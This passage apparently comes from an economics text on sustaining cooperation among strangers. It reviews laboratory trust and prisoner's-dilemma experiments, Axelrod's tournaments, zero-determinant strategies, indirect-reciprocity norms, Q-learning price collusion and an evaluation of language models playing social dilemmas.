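In 2009, Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari also studied cooperation under random matching, but varied how well players could monitor one another. They found that monitoring could increase cooperation significantly (Duffy, Xie and Lee, *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, 2011). By contrast, Duffy and Ochs found little benefit from showing subjects their current partner's past actions or payoffs.

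Two differences in design help to explain this. One is that Camera and Casari used groups of 4, in which a defection reaches everyone sooner. Under the contagion strategy, a defection takes an average of 1.5 further rounds to spread through a group of 4 and 2.5 through a group of 6. In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, subjects cooperated about twice as often in groups of 6 as in groups of 14, though even the smaller groups did not develop a lasting norm of cooperation.

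The other difference is that some of Camera and Casari's subjects could observe choices throughout the group, and in some cases who had made them. Players who can identify a cheat don't need contagion to punish them, so these results mainly support individual punishment.

Duffy and colleagues looked for contagion in a trust game, which should be more favorable because only one side can cheat. Three investors and three trustees met in random pairs each round, with δ = 0.8. An investor could keep 35 points or invest them. The trustee could then return 45 and keep 55, or keep all 100. Full trust was again an equilibrium, but without records, investors trusted and trustees returned the money in only about a third of encounters.

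Behavior within supergames did not look like contagion either. In supergames of at least five rounds, about 49% of first-round encounters were successful. Under contagion, distrust should then have spread quickly, but the success rate fell only slightly and unevenly over the next four rounds. The overall success rate was also no higher than in games with exactly five rounds, where contagion can't sustain trust.

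### Adding a record

Duffy and colleagues then gave investors information about the trustee they had just met. In the minimal version, they saw only what he had done in the previous round. In the full version, they saw his last ten choices and how often he had returned the money during the current supergame. In a third version, they could buy the full record for 2 points, and the trustee didn't know whether they had.

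Each group played under two or three of these conditions in turn. The table shows the share of encounters in which the investor trusted and the trustee returned the money.

| Order of conditions | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record, then minimal | 30% | 61% | |
| Minimal record, then none | 35% | 38% | |
| No record, then full, then for sale | 43% | 79% | 80% |
| Full record, then none, then for sale | 77% | 26% | 50% |

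A full record helped whether subjects played with it before or after playing without one. A minimal record helped only subjects who had already played without any record, perhaps because they had learned how badly things could go. In theory, too, a full record should work better. If investors see only the last round, a trustee who has just cheated can repair his record by returning the money once, but a full record would still show that he cheated. Each order was used in only three or four sessions, however, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

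The results for records on sale are harder to explain. Only about a quarter of investors bought them, but trust was still significantly higher than without records. Buyers partly protect other investors, since a trustee can't tell who has checked, but a quarter should have been too few to deter cheating. If investors who don't check always invest, a trustee who always returns the money can expect 275 points over a supergame. One who always keeps it can expect 100 in the first round and an average of 75 in each of the next four, or 400 in total. More than half of investors would have to check for honesty to earn more. Trustees may have overestimated how often investors checked, or they may have had other reasons to be honest.

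Records also helped in other experiments. Duffy and Ochs describe a study by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels in which one player decided whether to give a stranger a large sum or take a small one for himself. When generosity was expensive, people gave much less often if later partners couldn't see a score based on their past behavior. In an earlier experiment, Bolton and his colleagues compared feedback with lasting partnerships between buyers and sellers. Feedback improved trade considerably, but partnerships improved it more. A buyer who takes a chance on an unproven seller produces information that mostly benefits other buyers, whereas a buyer in a lasting partnership benefits from it herself.

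Records of past play don't always sustain cooperation. Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis revealed parts of each player's history in a modified prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. The choice of what to reveal strongly affected cooperation at first, but cooperation declined as subjects gained experience. Records may work better in trust games because investors can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him, which players in a prisoner's dilemma usually can't do.

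### Holding back the stakes

Andreoni and Samuelson tested starting small with 110 students, who each played 20 short games with different partners. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma played twice. In each round, a player could take x points for herself or give 3x points to her partner, which makes g and ℓ both 1/2. The two values of x always added up to 10, but the computer varied how much of the total came in the second round.

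| Share of stakes in round 2 | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 2 | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Two players earn 20 points in total if they never cooperate and 60 if they always do. The average joint payoff was highest when 60% of the stakes came in the second round. A curve fitted to all the data puts the best share at 65%, or 68% in the last ten games.

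Andreoni and Samuelson explain this with a model in which people differ in how confident they must be that a partner will cooperate before they cooperate themselves. A few always cooperate and others never do. Cooperating in the first round suggests that a player is one of the more willing ones, which encourages her partner to cooperate in the second. When stakes are moved to the second round, a player risks less by cooperating in the first and gains more if her partner cooperates in the second, so more people cooperate in the first. But some of them plan to defect when the stakes are high, so first-round cooperation becomes a less reliable sign of willingness. If too much of the stakes is moved, this outweighs the benefit.

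The data support the model's prediction that first-round cooperation rises gradually with the share of stakes held back. If everyone were either selfish or a tit-for-tat player, the selfish players should instead all switch from defecting to cooperating at the same share.

The benefit of starting small was modest, however, at 32.7 points compared with 31.2 for equal stakes, and it didn't come mainly from trust that lasted into the second round. Each decision to cooperate adds 2x to the pair's joint payoff. With 60% of the stakes held back, cooperation added about 8.8 points in the small first round but only about 3.8 in the larger second round. In games with real stakes in both rounds, 232 pairs began with mutual cooperation, but only 26 of them repeated it in the second round.

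In a follow-up, *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson let subjects choose the stakes. Both players proposed how to split the stakes between the first and second rounds, and the computer picked one proposal at random. On average, 36% of subjects started small in the first six games and 54% did in the last six of 20 games. In a session of 40 games, this share rose from 45% to 64%. The most profitable split was about the same as before, with 66% of the stakes in the second round.

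In the last ten of 20 games, pairs earned about 10% more than subjects in the original experiment, whose splits were random, partly because they avoided the worst splits. But they also earned about 19% more at comparable splits, when 40% to 60% of the stakes came in the second round. This gain isn't specific to starting small, because that range includes equal stakes and games that started slightly large.

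Andreoni and colleagues suggest that choosing balanced stakes signals good intentions. If a subject proposed one balanced split and the computer used a different balanced split, she knew that her partner had also proposed a balanced one. These subjects were more likely to cooperate in the last ten games, but there was no clear effect over all 20. Another possible explanation is that more cooperative people choose more balanced stakes. The comparison uses only two new sessions of 22 people, too few to determine how much of the gain comes from the signal.

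### When starting small is wasteful

In these two-round games, players lose nothing by holding back points in the first round, because they can still use them in the second. In most relationships, starting with a small deal means giving up the profit from a large one. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) include this lost profit in a repeated trust game and ask when testing a partner is worth it.

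The experiment compares two versions of the game. In the gradual version, an investor can choose no, low, medium or high trust in each round. In the all-or-nothing version, she can choose only no trust or high trust. With the baseline payoffs, an investor gets 24 a round without trust, 56 if the trustee returns high trust and 0 if he defaults. The trustee gets 15, 42 and 80 respectively. The game continues with probability 3/4, and the trustee's payoffs also shrink by a third each round, so his effective δ is 1/2. A selfish trustee defaults because defaulting and losing all later trust is worth 95 to him, while returning high trust forever is worth 84.

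In the all-or-nothing game, the investor's decision depends on μ, the probability that the trustee is honest:

- If she never trusts, she can expect a total of 24 × 4 = 96.
- If she trusts until the first default, an honest trustee brings her 56 × 4 = 224. A selfish one brings her 0 in the first round and a total of 72 afterwards.
- She therefore trusts if 224μ + 72(1 − μ) ≥ 96, which means that μ must be at least 0.158.

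If μ is somewhat below this threshold, the investor refuses to trust in the all-or-nothing game but would take a small risk in the gradual one, so the gradual game benefits both players. If μ is above the threshold, she trusts fully in the all-or-nothing game but usually still begins the gradual game with a test, because it limits her possible loss. This lowers the trustee's payoff, and for some values of μ he loses more than she gains, so the option to start small reduces their joint payoff even though she uses it sensibly.

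Kartal and colleagues ran both versions under four sets of conditions, with 684 students in 48 sessions. All participants knew that one trustee in eight was a computer that always returned the money. These computers alone make μ 0.125, so high trust was worthwhile in the baseline game if at least 3.8% of the human trustees were honest. The other treatments made trust riskier or less rewarding, and the last one also replaced three of the eight trustees with computers that always defaulted. In the table, joint efficiency is 0 if investors never trust and 1 if both sides always cooperate fully.

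| Treatment | Honest humans needed | Efficiency, gradual | Efficiency, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger loss from default | 15% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gain from trust | 24% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gain and three certain defaulters | 42% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The gradual game did better in only one of the four pairs, the one where honest trustees were scarcest relative to the number needed. It did worse in the baseline pair, and the differences in the two middle pairs were not statistically significant. The threshold argument predicts this pattern.

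In the gradual game, between 54% and 69% of investors began with low trust. This made the baseline version less efficient than the all-or-nothing game, where most investors chose high trust and trustees often returned it. Misuse of the gradual game does not explain investors' poor results, since roughly half followed an equilibrium strategy over the first two rounds, compared with about 11% expected from random play, and these strategies earned them more than the alternatives. Starting with high trust would not have helped them, because human trustees returned it only 24% of the time in the first round.

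These results limit what we can conclude from Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment. Starting small can be the best way to divide a fixed total and still be worse than trusting fully from the start. Kartal and colleagues raise this possibility for microcredit, where lenders often begin with loans too small to help the borrower much. They know of no field study showing that increasing loans so steeply is the best choice.

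### Separating strategy from kindness

Many subjects in these experiments are honest even when honesty costs them money. In Duffy and colleagues' five-round games, trustees had no strategic reason to return anything in the last round. The published averages for all five rounds and for the first four imply that investors still trusted in about 40% of last-round encounters, and that trustees returned the money in about 55% of those cases. The homemade prior in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment may reflect the same tendency. Even when experimenters add honest computer players to a game, they can't remove the honest people, so the true share of honest types is always partly unknown.

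Kindness also costs less when the stakes are small, which complicates the evidence on starting small. When a tenth of the stakes came in the first round, 78% of Andreoni and Samuelson's subjects cooperated in that round. When a tenth came in the second round instead, 38% cooperated in that round, although they had nothing left to gain from their partner. The gap of 40 percentage points is only a rough measure of the strategic motive, because subjects in the second round had also seen how their partner behaved in the first. Much of the cooperation in small opening rounds may therefore show only that people don't mind being generous with small sums.

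The rules of the game may change how kind people are. In Kartal and colleagues' experiment, trustees who received high trust in the first round tended to return it more often in the all-or-nothing game than in the gradual one, though they faced the same choice. Frequent testing may signal distrust and discourage people from being honest for honesty's sake. Or the gradual game may help trustees see that defaulting is profitable. Many trustees said afterwards that they had wanted to cooperate, but the experiment can't show how many had misunderstood their incentives.

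The evidence on records is less vulnerable to this problem because the same people behaved differently when records appeared or disappeared, and their general kindness can't explain that change. Kindness could still explain part of how they responded to the records, since a kind investor who sees that a trustee has been honest may want to reward him even if she expects never to meet him again.

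## Computer tournaments and evolutionary simulations

Many laboratory subjects use tit-for-tat, although it is rarely subgame perfect. It may still do well against the rules that other people use. Researchers can explore this possibility with computer simulations because each simulated player follows a fixed rule.

In an evolutionary simulation, the players meet and collect payoffs. Each then tends to copy the rule of a randomly chosen role model if that player has earned more. Now and then a player switches to a random new rule, which modelers call a mutation. Szabó and Fáth explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that biologists link payoffs to reproductive success, while social scientists use the same models to study social learning.

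An evolutionary simulation shows which rules spread among those the researcher has allowed, but not whether the winner is a best reply among all possible rules. The full set is too large to search, so researchers often include only rules that depend on the last round or last few rounds, as Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) point out in *Direct reciprocity among humans*.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so g = 1 and ℓ = 1/2 after rescaling. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries.

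The second tournament attracted 63 programs, some from readers of computer magazines. This time the entrants didn't know how long the games would last, so they couldn't write programs that defected in the last round. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to five qualities: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it isn't designed to outscore its opponent, and it is easy to understand.

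Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in any single match, because it defects only after its opponent does. It wins tournaments by gaining points from mutual cooperation in many matches, so its success depends on which other strategies take part. Suppose the field contains only unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players. Ignoring the first round, a tit-for-tat player averages 3 points per round against cooperators and other tit-for-tat players, and 1 against defectors. A defector averages 5 against cooperators and 1 against everyone else. Defectors therefore score higher than tit-for-tat players whenever there are more unconditional cooperators than tit-for-tat players.

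In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 63 programs to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in the original tournament, won 31%. It resembles tit-for-tat but can break out of a cycle of retaliation, and it stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or mostly defect.

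The field favored tit-for-tat. Many entrants knew the first result and had designed their programs to cooperate with similar rules, and the programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average. Tit-for-tat usually still won when Knight and colleagues added up to four outside programs. But when they added all 209 programs from a modern library, it didn't make the top 16, most of which were programs that researchers had trained by machine. Borufsen's program came 16th, the best result for an original entry.

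Errors also hurt tit-for-tat. When the computer reversed 1% of moves in the original field, average cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The test is somewhat unfair, since many authors would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

### Rules that recover from mistakes

A rule that depends only on the last round consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the player's own move comes first.

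| Rule | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | x | 1 | x |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With occasional errors, two tit-for-tat players spend equal time in all four outcomes in the long run. Each therefore cooperates only half the time, however rare the errors are.

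Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability x. If x is too high, others can exploit the strategy. In Axelrod's game, a patient opponent gains 1 by defecting once. In the next round, generous tit-for-tat retaliates with probability 1 − x, which lowers her payoff by 1 + ℓ = 1.5 if she cooperates. She doesn't benefit from defecting if 1.5(1 − x) is at least 1, so x can be at most 1/3. At x = 1/3, two generous players who each make errors in 1% of their moves still cooperate about 97% of the time.

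Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it otherwise. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. With a 1% error rate, they cooperate about 97% of the time. Unlike tit-for-tat, this rule is subgame perfect whenever δ is at least g, because a defection gains g but forfeits one round of mutual cooperation. The rule is weak against a constant defector, with whom it cooperates every other round. The defector averages (1 + g)/2. If g is above 1, this is more than she could get by cooperating.

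Over many generations, a population can become too forgiving. When nearly everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators do about as well as players who retaliate, so their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors can then exploit them. Win-stay, lose-shift offers some protection because a player using it who defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator will keep defecting.

Simulated populations often cycle between cooperation and defection for this reason. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) found that large populations can mostly avoid these cycles. It studied games in which a player who helps gives up 95% of what her partner gains, which makes g and ℓ both 19. Under strong selection, a population of 1,000 spent nearly all its time cooperating when between 0.5% and 5% of players switched to a random rule in each generation.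 When these switches were very rare, the population spent more time defecting.

Frequent mutations quickly produce the tit-for-tat-like rules that can break up a population of defectors. In large populations, they also keep the rules varied, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Many earlier studies concluded that cooperation evolves only when helping requires little sacrifice, but they typically used small populations and rare mutations. Nowak's games are infinitely repeated without discounting, so the simulations don't show what would happen among impatient players.

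### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can force a fixed linear relation between her own average payoff and her opponent's, whatever the opponent does. They called these rules zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof. An extortionate strategy enforces

her payoff = χ × his payoff,

where χ is greater than 1 and mutual defection pays 0.

To construct one, she chooses her four probabilities so that, after every outcome,

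(probability that she cooperates next) − (1 if she just cooperated, 0 if not) = φ × (her payoff − χ × his payoff),

where φ is a small positive constant. The left side is the expected change in her cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because she can't keep cooperating more and more. The right side must then average zero too, which gives the relation.

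With g = ℓ = 1, χ = 2 and φ = 1/5, her probabilities of cooperating are 0.8, 0, 0.8 and 0. She plays tit-for-tat, except that she defects one time in five after he has cooperated. If he always cooperates, she averages 1.2 and he averages 0.6. Defecting more often would lower his payoff.

Extortion does badly in a population because extortioners also meet each other. Two of them soon stop cooperating and each get a payoff of 0. The next table gives the row player's average payoff when the other rule is a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in five.

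| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 0 | 2/3 |
| **Generous player** | 1/3 | 1 |

The extortioner gets twice as much as the generous player when they meet. But in a large population of both types, generous players earn more on average whatever the proportions, so extortioners die out. In a population of only two, the extortioner would win because she would only have to outscore her opponent.

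Zero-determinant strategies can also be generous. In this example, generous tit-for-tat ensures that its own payoff falls twice as far below 1 as its opponent's. Knight and colleagues added programs, including zero-determinant strategies, to Axelrod's field. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first, and the rest were spread across the ranking.

### Judging how people treat others

So far, players have responded only to their own partner's moves, which is direct reciprocity. Models of indirect reciprocity give everyone a good or bad label, usually called a reputation, that depends on how they treated others. Most use the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If two players simultaneously choose whether to donate to each other, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which g and ℓ both equal c/(b − c).

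Under the simplest norm, image scoring, donors who help get a good label and donors who refuse get a bad one. Players help only those with good labels. As with other first-order records, someone who refuses to help a cheat gets a bad label herself. Since g equals ℓ here, players would be willing to help those with good labels and refuse those with bad ones only if the reward for a good label took one exact value. Image scoring can resist unconditional defectors, but other rules can invade it.

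A better norm has to excuse justified punishment. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 combinations of a rule for acting and a norm for judging, where the judgment may depend on the donor's action and both players' labels. Only eight combinations, the "leading eight", were stable and kept cooperation high. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) list them in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, and they share this pattern:

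| Donor and recipient | Donor should | Label after helping | Label after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good, bad | Refuse | Either | Good |
| Bad, good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad, bad | Depends on the norm | Either | Either |

The three open judgments give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. When both players are bad, the donor should help only if helping earns a good label and refusing doesn't.

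A simple calculation shows why they are stable. Suppose errors are very rare and each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round. A player who wrongly refuses to help saves c, but she has a bad label until her next turn as a donor, when she can regain a good one by helping a good recipient. Before then she will be a recipient once on average, so she can expect to lose a benefit of b. Since b is greater than c, a patient player helps.

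*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) extended the search to 1,048,576 combinations of strategy and norm, and to games other than the prisoner's dilemma. It let the judgment depend on both players' moves as well as both labels. A cluster of 1,024 combinations was highly stable and highly cooperative. In all of them, good players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, and the norm is "consistent", meaning that when the partner follows the same strategy, the norm labels a player good exactly when that player does what the strategy prescribes.

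Only two of the leading eight are consistent. One is stern judging, which condemns helping a bad person. Some other members of the eight approve of such help, and unconditional cooperators can invade those members in stag hunts, games in which each player does best by matching the partner's move. The second consistent member is consistent standing, which also requires two bad players to cooperate with each other. It is the only one of the eight that is stable in every kind of game Peña and colleagues studied, provided that judgment errors are very rare and players carry out their moves correctly.

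### When observers disagree

Both of these recent studies assume that labels are public, so everyone agrees on who is good. If people form their own opinions and sometimes make mistakes, stern judging stops working. Uchida and Sasaki examine this case in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013).

Suppose Ann and Bob watch Carol decide whether to help Dan. Under stern judging, each approves of Carol if she helps someone they consider good or refuses to help someone they consider bad. Ann and Bob will therefore agree about Carol if they agree about Dan, and disagree about her if they don't. In this way, existing disagreements spread to new people, and each mistaken judgment can create a new disagreement.

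If each observer misjudges 1% of actions, two observers who began in full agreement disagree on 17% of the other players after everyone has been judged ten times. In the long run they disagree on half, the same as if they had judged at random. This happens at any error rate above zero, although a lower rate delays it. A constant defector is then as likely to look good as anyone else, so nobody has a reason to help. With public labels and the same error rate, 99% of players would have good labels.

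Simple standing, another of the leading eight, is more lenient and works better. Players get a bad label only for refusing to help a good recipient. Helping always earns a good label, so observers agree about everyone who helps, apart from new mistakes. With a 1% error rate, a typical player looks bad to about 2% of the others, so players still help about 98% of the time.

But leniency makes it easier for unconditional helpers to spread. They look bad to only 1% of observers, so they receive help slightly more often, which raises their payoff by 0.01b a round. They also help the 2% whom others would refuse, which lowers it by 0.02c. In this example, if b is more than twice c, they do better than players who follow the norm, and simple standing cannot resist them. Once they become common, defectors can exploit them.

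*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) considers another possibility, that people could compare opinions before they act. If everyone always reached agreement, the results for public labels would apply again. Even then, real people may not follow these norms. Glynatsi and colleagues note that the evidence is mixed on whether people regard justified punishment as justified.

### A model that treats trust as a variable

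*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026) models trust as a number T between 0 and 1 that scales how strongly one actor reciprocates another's behavior. "Coopetition" means cooperating and competing at the same time, as a platform and its app developers do.

Each actor chooses a level of cooperation. The signal s is the partner's current level minus the partner's average over the last k periods. The actor's response is

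λ × T × (1 + ωD) × ρ₀Dᵑ × tanh(κs).

D ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the actor depends on the partner. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, and the other symbols are constants that set the strength of the response. If all the constants are 1, T is 0.7, and the partner's cooperation falls by 0.5, the response is −0.47 when D is 0.8 and −0.08 when D is 0.2.

Trust also changes, rising by 0.1 × s × (ceiling − T) after a positive signal and falling by 0.3 × |s| × T × (1 + 0.5D) after a negative one. In the example with high dependence, a signal of −0.5 lowers trust by 0.147, while a signal of +0.5 raises it by 0.015 if the ceiling is 1. Bad behavior also lowers the ceiling, which recovers slowly. The assumption that trust is easier to lose than to gain is therefore built into the model.

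Pant and Yu derive a threshold for cooperation, where c′ is the cost of cooperating slightly more:

ρ₀ > c′ / (λT(1 + ωD)κ).

According to this formula, reducing trust from 0.9 to 0.3 triples the reciprocity that cooperation requires. But the proof has two faults. It leaves out the factor Dᵑ, so the threshold should be five times higher when D is 0.2 and η is 1. More seriously, the response enters an actor's utility through the *partner's* current action, so it is the same whatever the actor does and gives her no reason to cooperate. The proof relies on the partner's future responses, but the utility function covers only the current period.

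In their simulation of a real market, Pant and Yu instead add the response directly to the actor's next level of cooperation. Actors reciprocate because the model's rules require it, not because it benefits them. Punishment is also short-lived because of how they measure the signal. If a partner permanently reduces cooperation by 0.5 and k is 5, the signals are −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and then 0, because after five periods the lower level is treated as normal.

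The authors tested the model against six targets in 15,625 parameter combinations, and it met them all. Four of the targets largely restate the formulas. Responses stay within bounds because tanh is bounded, and they are negative after a defection because tanh is negative for negative signals. Greater dependence strengthens responses because D multiplies them, and trust and reciprocity reinforce each other because the model multiplies the two.

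The other two results are more informative about how the model behaves. Cooperation emerged in 97.5% of combinations, and in 87.9% it recovered from a single defection within 2k periods. When reciprocity and initial trust were both at their lowest values, cooperation emerged in only 44%. However, the appendix lists different parameter values from the main text but reports the same numbers of successes, so it is unclear which values produced them.

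Pant and Yu also simulated relations between Apple and app developers from 2008 to 2024, and awarded the model 43 of 51 points for matching the history. They entered the main shocks by hand, including a sudden drop in large developers' cooperation when Epic Games sued Apple in 2020. They gave the model full marks for the timing of the historical phases, although they had supplied most of that timing themselves. In the main text, they give it no points for the size of the responses during the two periods of conflict, where the model had more to predict.

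## Experiments with learning programs and language models

The simulated players in the last section followed rules that researchers wrote or that a computer generated at random. Other experiments use programs that learn to play by trial and error or, more recently, language models that read the rules of a game and choose a move.

### Programs that learn to set prices

A simple learning program keeps a running average of what each action has earned and usually picks the action with the higher average. In a prisoner's dilemma, the average for defection ends up higher if the partner's behavior doesn't depend on the program's moves. Two such programs therefore tend to settle on mutual defection.

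A program that takes past moves into account can learn by a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table that estimates, for each combination of situation and action, the discounted payoff from that point on. After each round, it moves the entry it just used part of the way towards the payoff it received plus δ times the highest entry for the new situation. It usually picks the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time goes on.

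In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning to simulate two competing firms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) describe the setup in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. Each firm chose one of 15 prices based on the pair of prices from the previous round, which had 225 possible combinations. The single-round equilibrium price was about 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was about 1.93. With δ = 0.95, the programs learned to charge well above the equilibrium price. When the researchers forced one firm to undercut for a round, the other cut its price too, and then both prices went back up. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

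High prices aren't proof of punishment, however, since Hansen and colleagues got them from programs that had no means of punishing. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms charge a high price regardless of what happened before, and others under which they behave as if using grim trigger.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether the punishment was credible by training 1,024 pairs of programs, switching off the learning and examining the resulting tables. On average, prices had risen 67% of the way from the equilibrium price to the joint-profit price. When one program was forced to undercut the other for one round, prices fell and then recovered in nearly every pair, and in 92% of pairs the program that undercut lost more than it gained.

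But in an equilibrium no deviation is profitable, even one that lasts longer than a round. Because the partner's table was now fixed, the researchers could calculate the best possible reply to it. This reply earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own behavior. Both programs were playing a best reply in only one of the 1,024 pairs, so the rest weren't even in Nash equilibrium, let alone subgame perfect equilibrium. The high prices lasted because the programs had stopped experimenting before they found the profitable deviations. In five pairs trained until their behavior was stable, as in the original experiment, the best reply still earned 10.4% more on average.

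Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret their method as checking for profitable single deviations only in situations that normal play reaches. The one-shot deviation principle requires checking single deviations after every history, so a pair of strategies can pass the narrower test even if a player could gain from a longer deviation.

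The profitable deviations are the decisive evidence against punishment, and some of the other evidence is weaker. The programs also cut their prices after a forced price *increase*, and in 89% of pairs, play returned to the same prices or cycle of prices from all 225 situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this to mean that the recovery isn't part of a rule for deterring deviations. But win-stay, lose-shift also leads back to mutual cooperation from every situation, and it can be subgame perfect.

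The programs' strategies also worked only with the partner they had trained with. When the researchers paired programs from different training runs, prices rose only 13% of the way to the joint-profit price. In Calvano and colleagues' own test, the programs kept learning after they were given new partners. Their profits dropped sharply, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

It is unclear how much this matters for real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of this research uses Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms commonly set prices this way.

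### Four ways to support cooperation between language models

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, doesn't need thousands of practice rounds, because it can read a description of the game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own total points in four games:

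- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the running example, with g = ℓ = 1.
- **Trust game:** an investor and a trustee choose simultaneously.
- **Public goods game:** three players each decide whether to contribute a point to a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.

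When played only once, each game has a single equilibrium, and all the players would be better off if they cooperated instead. The researchers compared four ways of supporting cooperation. With repetition, players kept the same partners, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. With records, partners changed every round, but players could see what had happened in their new partners' last three rounds. A fuller version of the record also showed the histories of those partners' earlier partners. A mediator was a program that players could let move for them, knowing in advance what it would do. A contract set payments between players based on their moves. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

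Tewolde and colleagues prove that each method can support cooperation in subgame perfect equilibrium. If an outcome is better for every player than some equilibrium of the stage game, then the extended game has a subgame perfect equilibrium that produces that outcome. For repetition and the fuller records, this result also requires a high enough δ.

The proof uses the threat of returning to the stage-game equilibrium, which is Friedman's argument when the game is repeated. With fuller records, the players use good and bad labels. A mediator can cooperate for the players if all of them delegate to it and defect if any of them doesn't, so nobody gains by staying out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract can require each player to pay the other 2 for cooperating. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

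The theorem assumes that players can see the whole history, while the models saw only three rounds. For such short histories, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. But with a fixed partner in the prisoner's dilemma, three rounds of history are enough to sustain cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The players can respond to any defection with two rounds of mutual defection, restarting the punishment if either cooperates too early, and then return to cooperation. A player who cheats gains 1 but loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 during the punishment. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, however, so the theorem doesn't determine what the models will do.

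The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Game | Single game | Repetition | Simple record | Fuller record | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
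| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In single games, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

The researchers also simulated a population that started with equal shares of the six models, where models that earned more became more common. The average payoff fell to 0.02 in single games but rose to 0.99 with repetition and to about 1 with mediators and contracts. Models that defected too often became less common because others stopped cooperating with them. A different starting mix might lead to a different outcome.

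### Why records helped so little

Repetition increased cooperation much more with fixed partners than with changing ones, even though the changing partners could see records. The experiment didn't test changing partners without records, so it can't show how much changing partners reduced cooperation or how much the records restored.

The models did poorly in the prisoner's dilemma despite having enough information. Even the simple record listed both players' moves in each past match, which is all that the good and bad labels described earlier require. But the models didn't reward good records consistently. With changing partners, they cooperated more with someone who had cooperated in the previous round than with someone who had defected, but less than with someone who had no history yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

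The fuller record had a lower average than the simple one, mostly because of the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ and the length of the history. The simple record did better in three of the five versions, and the fuller one did better in the other two. The extra information clearly didn't help, but there is only weak evidence that it did harm. The models may have struggled with the long, nested histories.

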